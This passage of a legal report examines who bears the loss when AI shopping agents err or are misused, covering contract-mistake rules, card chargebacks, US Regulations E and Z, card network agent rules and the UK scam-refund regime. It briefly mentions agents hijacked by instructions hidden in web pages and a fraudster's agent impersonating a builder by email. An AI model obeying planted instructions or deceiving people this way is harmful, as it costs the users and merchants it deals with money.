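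The European Law Institute, a nonprofit that drafts proposals for European law, took an approach more protective of consumers. On 15 April 2025, its members adopted model rules on "digital assistants" (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). Article 22, as summarised in the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. Article 6 requires the assistant's supplier to let consumers confirm purchases, object to them, or opt out entirely. The rules also cover suppliers' liability to third parties, which could matter to a seller whose contract has been undone.

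| Text | Where it is law | Errors it lets someone undo |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, section 10 | 49 US states and the District of Columbia | A person's own slip when dealing with another party's software |
| UN Electronic Communications Convention, article 14 | 18 countries when UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law, for international business contracts | Much the same; the person can withdraw just the mistaken part |
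| UNCITRAL Model Law, article 8 | Only where a country enacts it | Unexpected actions by a party's software, if the other side should have noticed |
| European Law Institute rules, article 22 | Nowhere | An assistant's departures from what the consumer could reasonably expect |

Neither model is likely to become law soon in many places. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) expect legislators to have other priorities, and are drafting terms that businesses can put in their contracts in the meantime. The European Law Institute has not approved their working draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

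### A hundred bags instead of ten

Suppose an American café owner tells her AI agent to buy 10 bags of coffee at $20 each, and the agent orders 100. An employee of the roaster reads the order, accepts it and ships $2,000 worth of coffee. The roaster, the third party, never saw the owner's instruction.

The roaster starts in a strong position because there is a contract and the agent's order counts as the buyer's. Proskauer suggests that section 10 may help with misunderstood prompts, but the right to correct an error won't help the buyer, because she made no error herself. Even if she had typed 100 by mistake, the right wouldn't apply, because she would have typed it into her own agent, not the roaster's.

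The drafters discuss a nearly identical case, in which a buyer orders 100 widgets and the buyer's own system changes the number to 1,000. The outcome depends first on whether the two sides had agreed on a procedure for catching errors. Suppose the roaster had agreed to send the owner a summary of each order for approval before shipping. If the roaster forgot to send it and she would have spotted the mistake, she can cancel. If she approved it unread, she can't cancel on this ground.

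Without an agreed procedure, the general law of mistake applies. When only one party is mistaken, American courts usually let that party out of the contract only if the mistake seriously affects the bargain and the party did not bear the risk of it. Either the other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be grossly unfair. The café owner will struggle to show that she did not bear the risk, since she chose the agent and could have capped the size of its orders.

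Whether the roaster should have noticed the mistake depends on its records. If the owner has bought 10 bags every month for two years, the roaster should call to confirm an order for 100. If she is a new customer, it would have no reason to suspect a mistake. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* columnist whose AI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, an order no seller would suspect was a mistake. Article 8 would lead to much the same result as the law of mistake, because it too depends on what the seller should have known. The European Law Institute's rules would not help the owner because she is buying for a business, but they might let a consumer out of the contract even if the roaster had no reason to suspect a mistake.

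So the roaster can probably hold her to the contract, but it may cost her less than $2,000. If she refuses 90 of the bags, the roaster can usually claim only the difference between the contract price and the resale price, plus its expenses. If it resells them at $18 and has spent $60 on extra shipping, she owes $240. A roaster with plenty of stock might claim its lost profit instead. It could demand the full price for bags it can't resell, such as ones printed with the café's name. Consumers in the European Union can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason.

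### When both sides use agents

Now suppose the roaster's software accepts the order, with no employee involved. There is still a contract, but nobody could have noticed that the quantity looked odd.

An agreed checking procedure could still help, because this part of section 10 covers machine errors as well as human ones. But an agent that has misread 10 as 100 may well approve a summary that lists 100, so the check does little unless it reaches the owner or compares the order with her original words. The European Law Institute's confirmation rule is better directed because it applies to the assistant's supplier, who can ask the customer when the seller often can't.

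The law of mistake is awkward to apply to contracts made by machines because it depends on what the other side knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court applied it to two trading programs. After a fault on the Quoine cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's software sold ether for about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew and intended when he wrote the software. He had not been trying to exploit anyone's mistake, so the majority held that the trades were valid and Quoine was in breach. One judge dissented, arguing that any reasonable trader who learned of the prices would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

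The majority's test would suit the roaster well, because whoever set up its ordering system had never heard of the café. But the test is a poor fit for AI agents, which can read two years of orders before accepting a new one and so are better placed than a busy clerk to see that 100 is unusual. UNCITRAL considered a rule for deciding what a party knows when software acts for it, then left the matter to judges. Article 8 also covers what a party should have known, though, and a judge could reasonably include whatever was in the roaster's own records.

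Businesses that trade regularly can settle this in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner offer three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". One covers actions outside limits written into the contract, so the order for 100 bags would qualify if the contract capped orders at 50. Another depends on what both parties could reasonably expect, which brings back the argument about the café owner's past orders. The last covers departures from the objectives the user gave the agent. This would release the owner from the order even though the roaster could not see her instruction, so a roaster would be unwise to agree to it without a right to inspect her logs.

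### When the seller's agent makes the mistake

The seller's agent can also make the error, in which case the customer is the outsider. Suppose the roaster's agent sells the coffee at half price. The roaster cannot use the right to correct errors, which protects only individuals who make the error themselves. To undo the contract, it would have to show that the customer had reason to know the price was wrong, and half price could simply be a sale. Desai and Riedl describe a company founder who honoured the prices customers had received when his AI software misquoted them. Honouring such prices is good business, and the law would often have required it too.

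### Relying on an agent's word, or letting errors go

The first argument for protecting the party that relied on the agent is that the other party had more control over it. The café owner picked the agent, gave it access to her money and benefits when it works, while the roaster can see only the order. If customers could cancel by blaming their software, some who had changed their minds would do so, and the roaster could not easily disprove their claims because the customer and the agent's developer hold the records. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, similarly questioned whether the European Law Institute's rules are fair to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, thought some of the provisions might go too far and hold back innovation.

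On the other hand, an agent can make a much bigger mistake than its user would, and repeat it forty times before anyone checks. A consumer can't inspect an agent or negotiate its developer's terms. If the owner calls before the coffee leaves the warehouse, cancelling costs the roaster very little, while enforcing the order gives it a sale she never wanted.

The conditions in section 10 suggest a compromise. The law could let customers cancel an order that their own agent got wrong, on the same terms of prompt notice, return of the goods and no benefit taken, provided they also pay the seller's costs. In the example, the customer would pay for shipping both ways and perhaps for restocking. The customer would have a reason to supervise the agent, and the seller would be no worse off than before the order. This compromise would not work for services that the seller has already performed, or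 for goods that lose their value quickly. Technical limits, which Desai and Riedl prefer, make more sense there. The interface that agents use to place orders could refuse unusually large ones until a person confirms them.

Even a customer with a good legal argument has to either persuade the seller to return the money or sue, unless she paid by card and can dispute the charge.

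## Card chargebacks when an agent does the buying

A chargeback is the forced return of a card payment from the merchant's side to the cardholder after a dispute. If the café owner had paid for her hundred bags of coffee by card, she could have asked her bank for one. The process predates AI agents and assumes that a person chose what to buy. When an agent does the buying, the harmed third party may be a shop that filled a mistaken order, or a cardholder whose details somebody else's agent used.

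### How the money moves

Besides the cardholder and the merchant, a card payment involves two banks and a network. The issuer is the bank that gave the cardholder the card, and the merchant's bank collects card payments for the merchant. A network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the banks and writes the rules for disputes. American Express usually acts as both network and issuer.

| Stage | What happens | Who has the money |
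|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The issuer pays the merchant's bank, which pays the merchant | The merchant |
| Complaint | The cardholder disputes the charge, and the issuer usually credits her account while it investigates | The merchant has the payment, and the issuer has funded the credit |
| Chargeback | The issuer files the dispute with the network under a reason code | The issuer; the merchant's bank has normally debited the merchant |
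| Response | The merchant accepts the loss or sends evidence through its bank | Often the merchant's side again, though in Visa fraud disputes usually still the issuer |
| Ruling | If the banks still disagree, the network decides | The winner |

Each chargeback has a reason code, a number for the type of complaint, which determines what evidence the merchant needs. *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026) by Evidora, which sells dispute software, lists code 10.4 at Visa and 4837 at Mastercard for online purchases that the cardholder denies making. Other codes cover goods that never arrived or don't match their description. To contest a fraud claim, merchants typically submit the device and internet address used for the order, the result of the security code check, and proof of delivery.

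Cardholders generally have 120 days to dispute a purchase. The merchant's side then has roughly 30 to 45 days to respond, depending on the card network. If the dispute goes to a final ruling, the network decides from documents alone and the loser pays fees of several hundred dollars, so few small disputes get that far. The ruling only settles who keeps the money within the card system, so a merchant that loses can still sue the customer for the price.

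*The Next AI Frontier*, a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the issuer generally reimburses the cardholder first, then passes the loss to the merchant's bank, which passes it to the merchant. The merchant can avoid the loss by showing that the cardholder properly authorised the payment. If the merchant has gone out of business, its bank bears the loss. So the cardholder, unlike Shambaugh, has somebody solvent to collect from.

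### What American law guarantees

Card network rules are private contracts, but in the United States two federal regulations set minimum protections for consumers. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account, and Regulation Z covers credit cards.

| | Debit card (Regulation E) | Credit card (Regulation Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Most the consumer can lose to unauthorised payments | $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of it, and $500 after that. If she doesn't report a payment within 60 days of the statement showing it, there is no cap on later ones | $50 |
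| Payments that count as unauthorised | Those by someone without actual authority, if she gained nothing from them | Those by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority, if she gained nothing from them |
| Who must prove authority | The bank | The issuer |
| Disputes about the goods | Not covered | Covered if she didn't accept the goods or the merchant didn't deliver them as agreed |

Under Regulation Z, a consumer has 60 days from the statement to complain in writing to the card issuer, which must resolve the complaint within two billing cycles and at most 90 days. Under Regulation E, the bank has ten business days to resolve a complaint, or up to 90 days for a card purchase if it credits the consumer's account in the meantime.

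Card networks protect cardholders more than the law requires. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) notes that they have voluntarily removed cardholders' liability for unauthorised payments and added chargeback rights, including for debit cards. The networks recover the cost through the fees merchants pay to accept cards.

### Why an agent's mistake may still count as authorised

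*The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, gives the example of a consumer who asks an agent to buy a replacement filter, and the agent buys the wrong one at double the price. She did not want that purchase, but she may have no claim that it was unauthorised.

If she paid by debit card, the obstacle is an exception in Regulation E. Under the text in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a payment does not count as unauthorised if it was made by someone to whom the consumer "furnished the access device", unless she had already told the bank that this person may no longer pay. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, explains in its official guidance, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, that an access device can be a card, a PIN or any other means a consumer may use to start a transfer. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, concludes that once a consumer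 has handed over her credentials, the law presumes she authorised the agent's payments, even those she did not intend.

The bank wins even if the cardholder argues that an AI agent is not a "person", which in Regulation E means a human being or an organisation. If the agent is only a tool, she made the payment herself. If the company running the agent made it, she gave that company her card details.

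The credit card test gives much the same result, though it looks more generous. Somebody has apparent authority when the cardholder's own conduct gives outsiders reason to think that he is allowed to use the card. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation* (1991), a company gave a pilot its fuel card and told him not to use it for charter flights, but he charged about $89,000 of fuel to it for such flights. The appeals court held that the use was not unauthorised, because the fuel sellers couldn't have known about the restriction. A shop that receives an agent's order knows just as little about what the user asked for.

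Paying the bills without complaint can also create apparent authority. In *DBI Architects v. American Express* (2004), an accounting employee with no permission to use the company's card ran up personal charges on it, and the company kept paying them. The appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the company's failure to read the statements did not by itself give her apparent authority, but that repeatedly paying her charges did. Someone who lets an agent shop for months and pays every bill is in a similar position.

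The Consumer Bankers Association thinks it is unclear "at best" whether an agent has this sort of authority, while Goodwin regards disputes between users and their banks as largely settled. Goodwin's view seems better for ordinary mistakes. The consumer has a stronger argument if an attacker hijacked the agent with instructions hidden in a web page, since she never gave the attacker her card. She may also have a stronger argument if she gave the agent a restricted token instead of the card, because a token that only the agent can use is arguably not a means that "a consumer" may use to pay. Both arguments are untested.

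If an agent keeps placing orders that the cardholder doesn't want, the most useful thing she can do is tell the bank, because under Regulation E any payment the agent makes after that is unauthorised.

### Twelve lamps instead of one

Suppose a man asks his agent to buy one $75 lamp, and the agent orders twelve from a small online shop for $900. The shop paid $45 for each lamp and spends $40 shipping the extra eleven. It had no dealings with the agent's developer and never saw the man's instruction, so it is the third party. The man pays by credit card and disputes $825, the price of the extra eleven.

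None of the reason codes fits his complaint. The lamps arrived, they match their description, and the shop charged the right amount for what the agent ordered. A fraud claim is awkward too, because he accepts that one of the lamps is his.

The cardholder's best legal argument is that he did not accept the goods, which may be true if he turns the parcel away at the door. Under American sales law, a buyer who refuses goods without the right to do so has broken the contract but has not accepted the goods. His issuer might then have to credit him. The shop could sue him for its losses, but it is unlikely to do so over one box of lamps.

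| Outcome | The man | The shop |
|---|---|---|
| The shop agrees to a return | Pays for one lamp and, say, $60 in return postage | Loses its $40 shipping cost |
| The shop loses the chargeback and never gets the lamps back | Pays for one lamp and has twelve | Loses $555: lamps worth $495, the shipping, and perhaps a $20 dispute fee |
| The shop wins the chargeback | Pays $900 for twelve lamps | Keeps the sale, less any dispute fee |

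The situation in the second row shouldn't happen often, because a cardholder who disputes goods normally has to return them or at least try to. A fraud claim doesn't require this, because a genuine fraud victim never received anything. That gives a dishonest or merely impatient customer a reason to pick the fraud option on the bank's form.

The table doesn't include the agent's developer, the party that made the mistake, because a chargeback moves money only between the issuer, the merchant's bank and the merchant. FBT Gibbons' *When the AI Purchase Goes Wrong* predicts that many early disputes will depend on which existing category they can be made to fit, rather than on who was responsible. A merchant that loses such a dispute can try to claim against the developer, but the two have no contract and the merchant's loss is purely economic.

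### A stranger's agent with a stolen card number

Suppose a thief gives his agent a woman's credit card number, and the agent buys three pairs of $400 headphones from an online store. She has never used an AI agent and has no connection with the thief.

The cardholder sees the $1,200 charge on her statement and calls her issuer. Regulation Z limits her loss to $50, and the official commentary reduces that to zero when the thief used only the card number online. The issuer credits her, files a chargeback under the fraud code, and usually recovers the money from the store, which has already shipped the headphones.

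This process requires less of a harmed outsider than any other covered so far. She doesn't need to know that an agent was involved, find out who ran it, or prove that anybody was careless. To charge her, the issuer must show that she authorised the payment. An agent ID would make no difference to her, but it might matter to the store, which now needs to find the thief.

She would be worse off with a debit card, because the money leaves her account at once and she may have to wait ten business days for a credit. Under Regulation E, if the thief's agent takes $30 a week and she doesn't notice it on her statements, she can also lose every payment made more than 60 days after the bank sent the first statement showing one. Agents are well suited to this kind of theft because they can keep making small payments across many merchants.

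Chargebacks help only people whose cards were charged. Shambaugh had no payment to dispute. The tennis player who lost her court could get her money back by disputing the charge on the grounds that the booking site had not provided the service. The site would then bear the loss, and the man whose agent cancelled her slot would pay nothing.

### How well the process works

Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026) reports that Visa handled more than 106 million disputes in 2025, up 35 per cent since 2019. Since Visa analyses over 200 billion transactions a year, that is at most about one dispute per 1,900 payments. Payments grew faster than disputes, from about 138 billion in Visa's 2019 financial year.

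Merchants lose most chargebacks. In a 2016 paper, Fumiko Hayashi, Zach Markiewicz and Richard Sullivan of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City studied records from companies that process more than a fifth of American card payments. They found that about half of chargebacks were for fraud and that merchants bore the loss in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. The data are old, and they include chargebacks that merchants never contested, so merchants bear the loss less often when they do contest one. According to the Federal Reserve, merchants bore nearly half of the 2021 fraud losses on debit cards from large banks, and the banks bore about a third.

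Nobody has a reliable figure for how many cardholders misuse the chargeback process. The widely quoted estimates come from companies that sell protection against such misuse. In the dispute file, a cardholder's denial looks the same whether they are lying, have forgotten the purchase, or have a teenager who used their password to make it.

Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 gives merchants a way to defeat false fraud claims. As introduced in 2023, it lets a merchant point to two earlier undisputed purchases on the same card with matching details, such as the same device or internet address. This may not work for agents that run on a company's servers, because the purchase comes from a machine the cardholder has never used. It should still work for a tool like Comet, which runs on the shopper's computer. Chargeflow, a dispute-management company, notes that Visa changed the evidence rules again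 from 24 October 2026.

### Records of what the user asked for

The most useful evidence in the lamp dispute would be a trustworthy record of what the man asked the agent to do. The payments industry is building such records, partly because the merchant's usual evidence shows that a particular agent placed the order but not that a human told it to.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Google's Agent Payments Protocol produces two signed records. An Intent Mandate records the user's instructions, including limits such as a maximum price. A Cart Mandate confirms a particular purchase, which either the user approved or the agent made within those instructions. In March 2026, Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, a similar system developed with Google (Fourez 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). It links the cardholder's identity, the instructions, and the agent's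 dealings with the merchant in a single record (PPC Land, *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer could reshape how AI buys*).

A signed record is reliable only if the agent interpreted the user's instruction correctly. If an agent misreads "a lamp" as "a dozen lamps" and the system stores the misreading as the instruction, the record will make the mistaken order look proper. Fortune (2026) describes a remedy in which the user approves the limits before the agent starts, and the agent's provider keeps both those limits and the user's original words so that investigators can compare them. This does little for users who approve the limits without reading them, as with the unread order summaries that led to a buyer losing the right to cancel.

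FBT Gibbons lists five records that are likely to decide these disputes. The developer or platform has the user's instruction, the permissions in force when the agent acted, and a record of how the agent reached its choice. The merchant has the terms it showed, and the payment companies have the authorisation. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from a company that builds web agents, points out that the networks' public dispute guides have no field for the user's instructions and no standard for evidence of the agent's reasoning. Chargeflow adds that most consent records still do not reach merchants automatically.

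It also matters when a merchant sees the record. If the lamp shop saw the instruction to buy one lamp before it shipped twelve, it could have stopped the order, so it would be fair to make it bear the loss. If only the agent's platform had the record, it shows that the platform's agent made the mistake and that the shop had no way to know. But a bank that asks only whether the cardholder authorised twelve lamps might charge the shop because of it. Better records won't protect merchants unless the rules about who pays also change.

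*Acting with AI* proposes that courts count missing logs against whoever controlled them. Card networks could adopt a similar rule without waiting for the courts, because they already decide which agents may use their cards. Under that rule, a platform that could not produce the user's instruction would pay for the disputed order.

### What the networks have changed

Visa's rulebook now covers agents. The new framework dates from 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Goodwin explains that companies offering agent payments must register with Visa, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match those instructions, and keep records. TinyFish quotes a rule that makes the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

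That seems to conflict with Evidora's report that Visa applies its zero-liability guarantee to purchases by agents. The two are compatible if, as Visa probably intends, the guarantee covers stolen cards and hijacked agents but not an agent's own mistakes. The man would then have to pay for his twelve lamps unless he can use his rights under Regulation Z, which a network rule cannot take away.

Visa also checks each agent purchase against limits the user has set, such as a maximum price. A $100 limit would have blocked the $900 order and prevented the dispute, but it would not have blocked an order for twelve $8 light bulbs, which totals $96. TinyFish reports that by July, more than 30 European issuers were taking part in live purchases with four merchants.

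Mastercard has been slower to update its rules. FBT Gibbons found in April that Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents, so a disputed agent purchase falls under provisions written for other situations. Mastercard relies instead on the restricted tokens in its Agent Pay programme. TinyFish found in July that neither network had a public reason code for an agent's mistakes.

Part of the difficulty is that the networks sort payments into those the cardholder makes and those the merchant makes later under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription, and an agent's purchase fits neither category. This affects who pays for fraud, because the issuer generally takes on that risk when it has confirmed the cardholder's identity at checkout, typically by sending a code to the cardholder's phone or asking for a fingerprint. An agent usually can't complete either check. In *Agentic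 commerce liability is still being written*, Suresh, who runs agent payments at the payment processor Worldpay, says that issuers do generally carry the fraud risk when a verified agent uses a properly issued token, and that her merchants are mainly uncertain about liability for mistakes.

In April 2026, American Express announced that it would protect customers from charges caused by a registered agent's error. The terms in *The next generation of commerce* apply to the company's US credit cards and describe the cover as something it will offer "in the future". A purchase would qualify only if the agent had sent American Express the instruction the customer confirmed and the purchase differed from it. The customer would first have to try to return the goods where possible. American Express would then cover the charge and other reasonable costs. It may refuse if the instruction was too subjective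 to check, such as a request for the "best" lamp.

If the man used an American Express card, his confirmed request for one lamp would be easy to compare with the order for twelve. He would offer to return the lamps. American Express could cover the $825 if the shop refused, and would cover his return postage if it accepted. But the terms may exclude mistakes that are harder to check, and agents make many of those. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that follows all of a traveller's instructions but books a connecting flight that leaves him an hour to clear customs and recheck his bags, which makes the flight nearly useless to him.

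The commitment protects the customer, but Suresh notes that it does not settle what merchants must absorb when the dispute is about the agent's behaviour. If American Express bears the cost, the lamp shop loses nothing, and this would be the only one of these programmes in which neither the shopper nor the shop pays for an agent's mistake. If American Express recovers the money from the shop, it has made the shop's position worse. American Express invites merchants to share the contents of the shopping cart to help resolve disputes, an executive told Digital Commerce 360 (2026), but sharing is optional.

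Under its Seller Protection programme, PayPal looks at whether somebody authorised the payment and whether the item arrived, not whether a person or an AI placed the order. A seller qualifies if PayPal marked the payment as eligible and the seller shows delivery to the address on the transaction page and answers PayPal's questions on time. If the man claimed that he never authorised the lamp order, a shop with a delivery record could keep its money without knowing anything about his instructions. This approach is cheap to run and suits the seller. It does less for a buyer whose agent ordered the wrong thing, such as twelve unwanted lamps, because the order still counts as delivered.

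### Objections from merchants and banks

Merchants expect to pay when shoppers dispute purchases made by their agents. Suresh says that without a signed record of the shopper's instruction, the outcome of a dispute is uncertain and issuers tend to favour the cardholder. She also expects customers to claim falsely that their agent went rogue. Goodwin says shoppers who dislike what the agent chose can claim they did not receive what they agreed to buy. A merchant with too many chargebacks risks penalties or losing its ability to take cards, so even disputes over small sums can threaten a business.

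Large retailers can make an agent's developer accept this risk by contract, but a small shop like the lamp seller's probably can't. It can refuse orders from agents, as many retailers do, and lose the sales. At a conference covered in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (Kahn, 2026), Courtney Robinson of the financial data company Akoya said that liability was "wide open right now and being negotiated company to company". Ben Leventhal, who runs a restaurant rewards company, thought merchants would keep bearing fraud losses, as they already do for most online purchases.

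Banks worry mainly about the volume of disputes. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that dispute systems built for human shoppers could not cope if agents multiply the number of purchases, particularly if one fault makes every copy of an agent buy the wrong product on the same day. Customers will call their bank even when it did nothing wrong, and the bank may be unable to see what the agent did or why. The association has a stake in the matter, since its members would have to reimburse customers, but its concern is reasonable. Each mistaken order needs a separate chargeback, even when a single software update caused ten thousand of them.

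The association prefers private network rules that would bind developers as well as banks and merchants. The rules would fill the gap in the lamp case, where the process does not include the company whose software misread the order. They would also be quicker than legislation, because a developer that refused the terms could not use the cards.

These rules would cover only payments made through a card network. An agent looking for the lowest fees might pay by bank transfer or in stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value), and the customer would lose the right to a chargeback without being asked.

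## Refunds for bank transfers: the UK reimbursement rule

In the United Kingdom, a customer can get a refund if a fraudster tricks her into sending money by bank transfer, for example to a fake investment fund or to somebody posing as her builder. This type of fraud is called authorised push payment fraud. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims out of their own funds, whether or not anyone identifies the fraudster. In June 2026 Seers reported for Reuters that the UK was still the only country to require this.

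### Why transfers were final

Card networks' rules let them reverse a payment through a chargeback. With a bank transfer, the customer tells her own bank to send money to an account she names. Most British transfers go through Faster Payments, which usually delivers the money within seconds and has no equivalent of a chargeback. Honest sellers and fraudsters both like this because the payment isn't reversed after it arrives.

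The law didn't help victims of this kind of fraud either. Banks had to refund payments that a customer had not authorised, but these victims had authorised theirs. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), a woman had transferred £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates because a fraudster had convinced her that this would protect her savings. The UK Supreme Court held that a bank must carry out its customer's clear instructions and has no duty to question them.

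Many large banks signed a voluntary refund code in 2019. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), a study the regulator commissioned, reports that the code's members refunded 68 per cent of what their customers lost in 2023. Firms outside the code refunded 17 per cent, excluding one bank that had its own guarantee.

Parliament then passed a law in 2023 that required the Payment Systems Regulator to make refunds compulsory. Under the *FPS Reimbursement Rules* (2026) of Pay.UK, the company that runs Faster Payments, the original transfer remains final and the firms pay the victim a separate sum.

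### What the rule requires

The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) gives the main terms.

| Term | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Who can claim | Individuals, very small businesses and small charities |
| Time limit for claiming | 13 months from the last payment in the scam |
| Time limit for refunding | Five business days; the victim's bank can pause the clock to gather information but must decide by the 35th business day |
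| Most that firms must refund | £85,000 per claim |
| Optional deduction (the "excess") | Up to £100 per claim |
| Who pays | The victim's bank and the bank that received the money, half each |

The rule covers only payments between UK accounts made through Faster Payments or CHAPS, a same-day system that people mostly use for large sums such as house purchases. Philipp's transfers abroad would therefore still not qualify. The fraudster must have deceived the victim about who was getting the money or what it was for. The rule does not cover disputes with a genuine supplier whose goods were late or faulty. It also does not protect someone who moves pounds to her own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and then pays a fraudster in cryptocurrency.

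A bank can refuse to refund a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. The regulator expects customers to pay attention to a specific warning that a payment is probably a scam, report the fraud promptly, answer reasonable questions, and let the bank tell the police. To refuse a refund because a customer failed to do one of these things, the bank must also prove "a significant degree of carelessness", which is a higher bar than ordinary negligence.

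Banks cannot use the negligence exception or deduct the excess if the customer was vulnerable, meaning that her personal circumstances made her especially susceptible to harm. A recent bereavement might count, but only if it affected her ability to protect herself from this particular scam.

Firms also had to include the right to a refund in their customers' contracts by April 2025, so a customer can enforce it in court. If a firm refuses a refund, the customer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service before going to court.

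### A £6,000 loss

Suppose a fraudster has an AI agent that reads a builder's hacked email. Posing as the builder, the agent writes to one of the builder's customers and gives her new account details for payment. She transfers £6,000 for her kitchen, then discovers the fraud and calls her bank at ten on a Monday morning.

Her bank has two business hours to notify the bank that received the money, which has until the end of Thursday to send any evidence it holds. Her bank alone decides the claim and must refund her by the end of the following Monday unless it has paused the deadline. It can then bill the receiving bank, which has five business days to pay.

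| Situation | She receives | Her bank pays | The receiving bank pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her bank deducts the full excess | £5,900 | £2,950 | £2,950 |
| Her bank chooses not to deduct it | £6,000 | £3,050 | £2,950 |
| She was vulnerable | £6,000 | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Her bank proves gross negligence | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

In the second row, her bank bears the whole cost of waiving the excess, because the rules calculate the other bank's share as if the excess applied. If she had sent £4,000 to one bank and £2,000 to another, those two banks would split the £2,950 two to one.

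If the receiving bank later recovers the full £6,000, each bank gets its £2,950 back and she gets the remaining £100. Both banks therefore have a reason to try to recover the money even after they have reimbursed her.

She never has to find out that an agent wrote the email, and she doesn't have to name anybody.

### Refunds before and after

Frontier Economics found that firms refunded 54 per cent of all confirmed losses by value before the rule and 65 per cent after it. These losses include many that the rule excludes. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports 88 per cent, or £316 million, for October 2024 to March 2026, but this covers only claims that the banks accepted as eligible. The 65 per cent figure is a better guide to what a typical victim can expect.

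The industry's own figures are less favourable. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), victims lost £576.4 million in 2025 and got back 61 per cent of it, compared with 56 per cent in 2024 and 62 per cent in 2023, before the rule took effect. The share returned is no higher than in 2023 largely because the mix of scams has changed. In purchase scams, where the victim pays for goods that never arrive, it rose from 65 per cent in 2023 to 78 per cent in 2025. But investment scams, where victims get back only about half their money, grew from 23 to 38 per cent of all losses over the same period. UK Finance's figures also include payments abroad and losses by larger businesses, which the rule doesn't cover.

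Customers made about 438,300 claims in the rule's first 18 months, of which about 301,500 qualified. Firms closed 82 per cent of claims within five business days and 98 per cent within 35.

How much a victim gets still depends on their bank. Frontier Economics found that individual firms refunded between 21 and 94 per cent of losses. Some of that gap comes from differences in how firms record claims and how many of their customers fall for scams the rule doesn't cover. But firms also judge customers' caution differently. One rejected more than a quarter of claims for lack of caution, while others never used that exception.

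### Whether the rule reduced fraud

Frontier Economics estimates that losses to scams over Faster Payments were 21 per cent (£73 million a year) lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. UK Finance reported a 19 per cent rise in 2025. The figures are compatible because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Victims of investment scams can take 18 months to realise they were scammed, which means many of the cases banks closed in 2025 began before the rule.

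The rule's contribution to the fall is harder to estimate, because the rule applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. The best evidence of its effect is that the firms with the worst records improved most. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut it by between 52 and 94 per cent. Firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, so this pattern alone proves little, but banks also told the evaluators that they had spent more on prevention because of the rule.

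The new controls and paperwork cost firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, which is less than the £73 million reduction in fraud. But if the rule caused all of the recent growth in overseas scams, the net result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain, even after allowing for a fall in scams that victims have yet to report. The rule has clearly moved losses from victims to banks, but its effect on the total is probably good but small.

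### The side effects people predicted

The regulator allowed the £100 excess because it feared that people would take less care if they expected a refund. Banks have rejected only about 3 per cent of claims for lack of caution, and 0.5 per cent of claims by value because the customer was lying. These low rates are weak evidence that the rule hasn't encouraged carelessness or false claims, since banks say both are hard to prove and a few suspect that false claims have risen. A January 2025 survey provides stronger evidence, as only 24 per cent of people knew that the rule existed. People are unlikely to take risks because of a refund they haven't heard of, though that could change as awareness grows.

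Banks added warnings, checks and delays, mostly on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, payments abroad and payments that looked suspicious, but use of Faster Payments kept growing. The regulator had predicted that extra checks and late payments would cost customers between £6 million and £25 million. Frontier Economics did not estimate the actual cost.

**Costs to small firms.** The Payment Systems Regulator first set the cap on refunds at £415,000, but cut it to £85,000 eleven days before the rule began (Regulation Tomorrow, *PSR issues policy statement confirming maximum level of reimbursement for Faster Payments*, 2024). It took into account firms' warnings that large claims could threaten their solvency and deter investors (Payment Systems Regulator, *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement*, 2024). Once the rule began, at most firms refund costs fell or rose by less than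 0.5 per cent of revenue. They rose by more at three firms, including one where the increase was 2.6 per cent of revenue. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that firms had left the market, but its data cover only a year. The lower cap still covers more than 99 per cent of eligible claims in full.

The prediction that fraud would move elsewhere has held up best. Losses from personal accounts to overseas scams were stable until 2023, then rose from £21 million that year to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they were already growing before the rule. Most people Frontier Economics interviewed thought fraudsters had switched at least partly to routes the rule does not cover.

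### Brazil: following the money

Brazil tries to recover the stolen money instead. Pix, the instant payment system its central bank launched in 2020, has had a special return mechanism since November 2021. The victim has 80 days to complain to her bank. The recipient's bank then freezes whatever is left in the account, and the two banks have up to seven days to decide whether the payment was fraudulent. If it was, the frozen money goes back to her.

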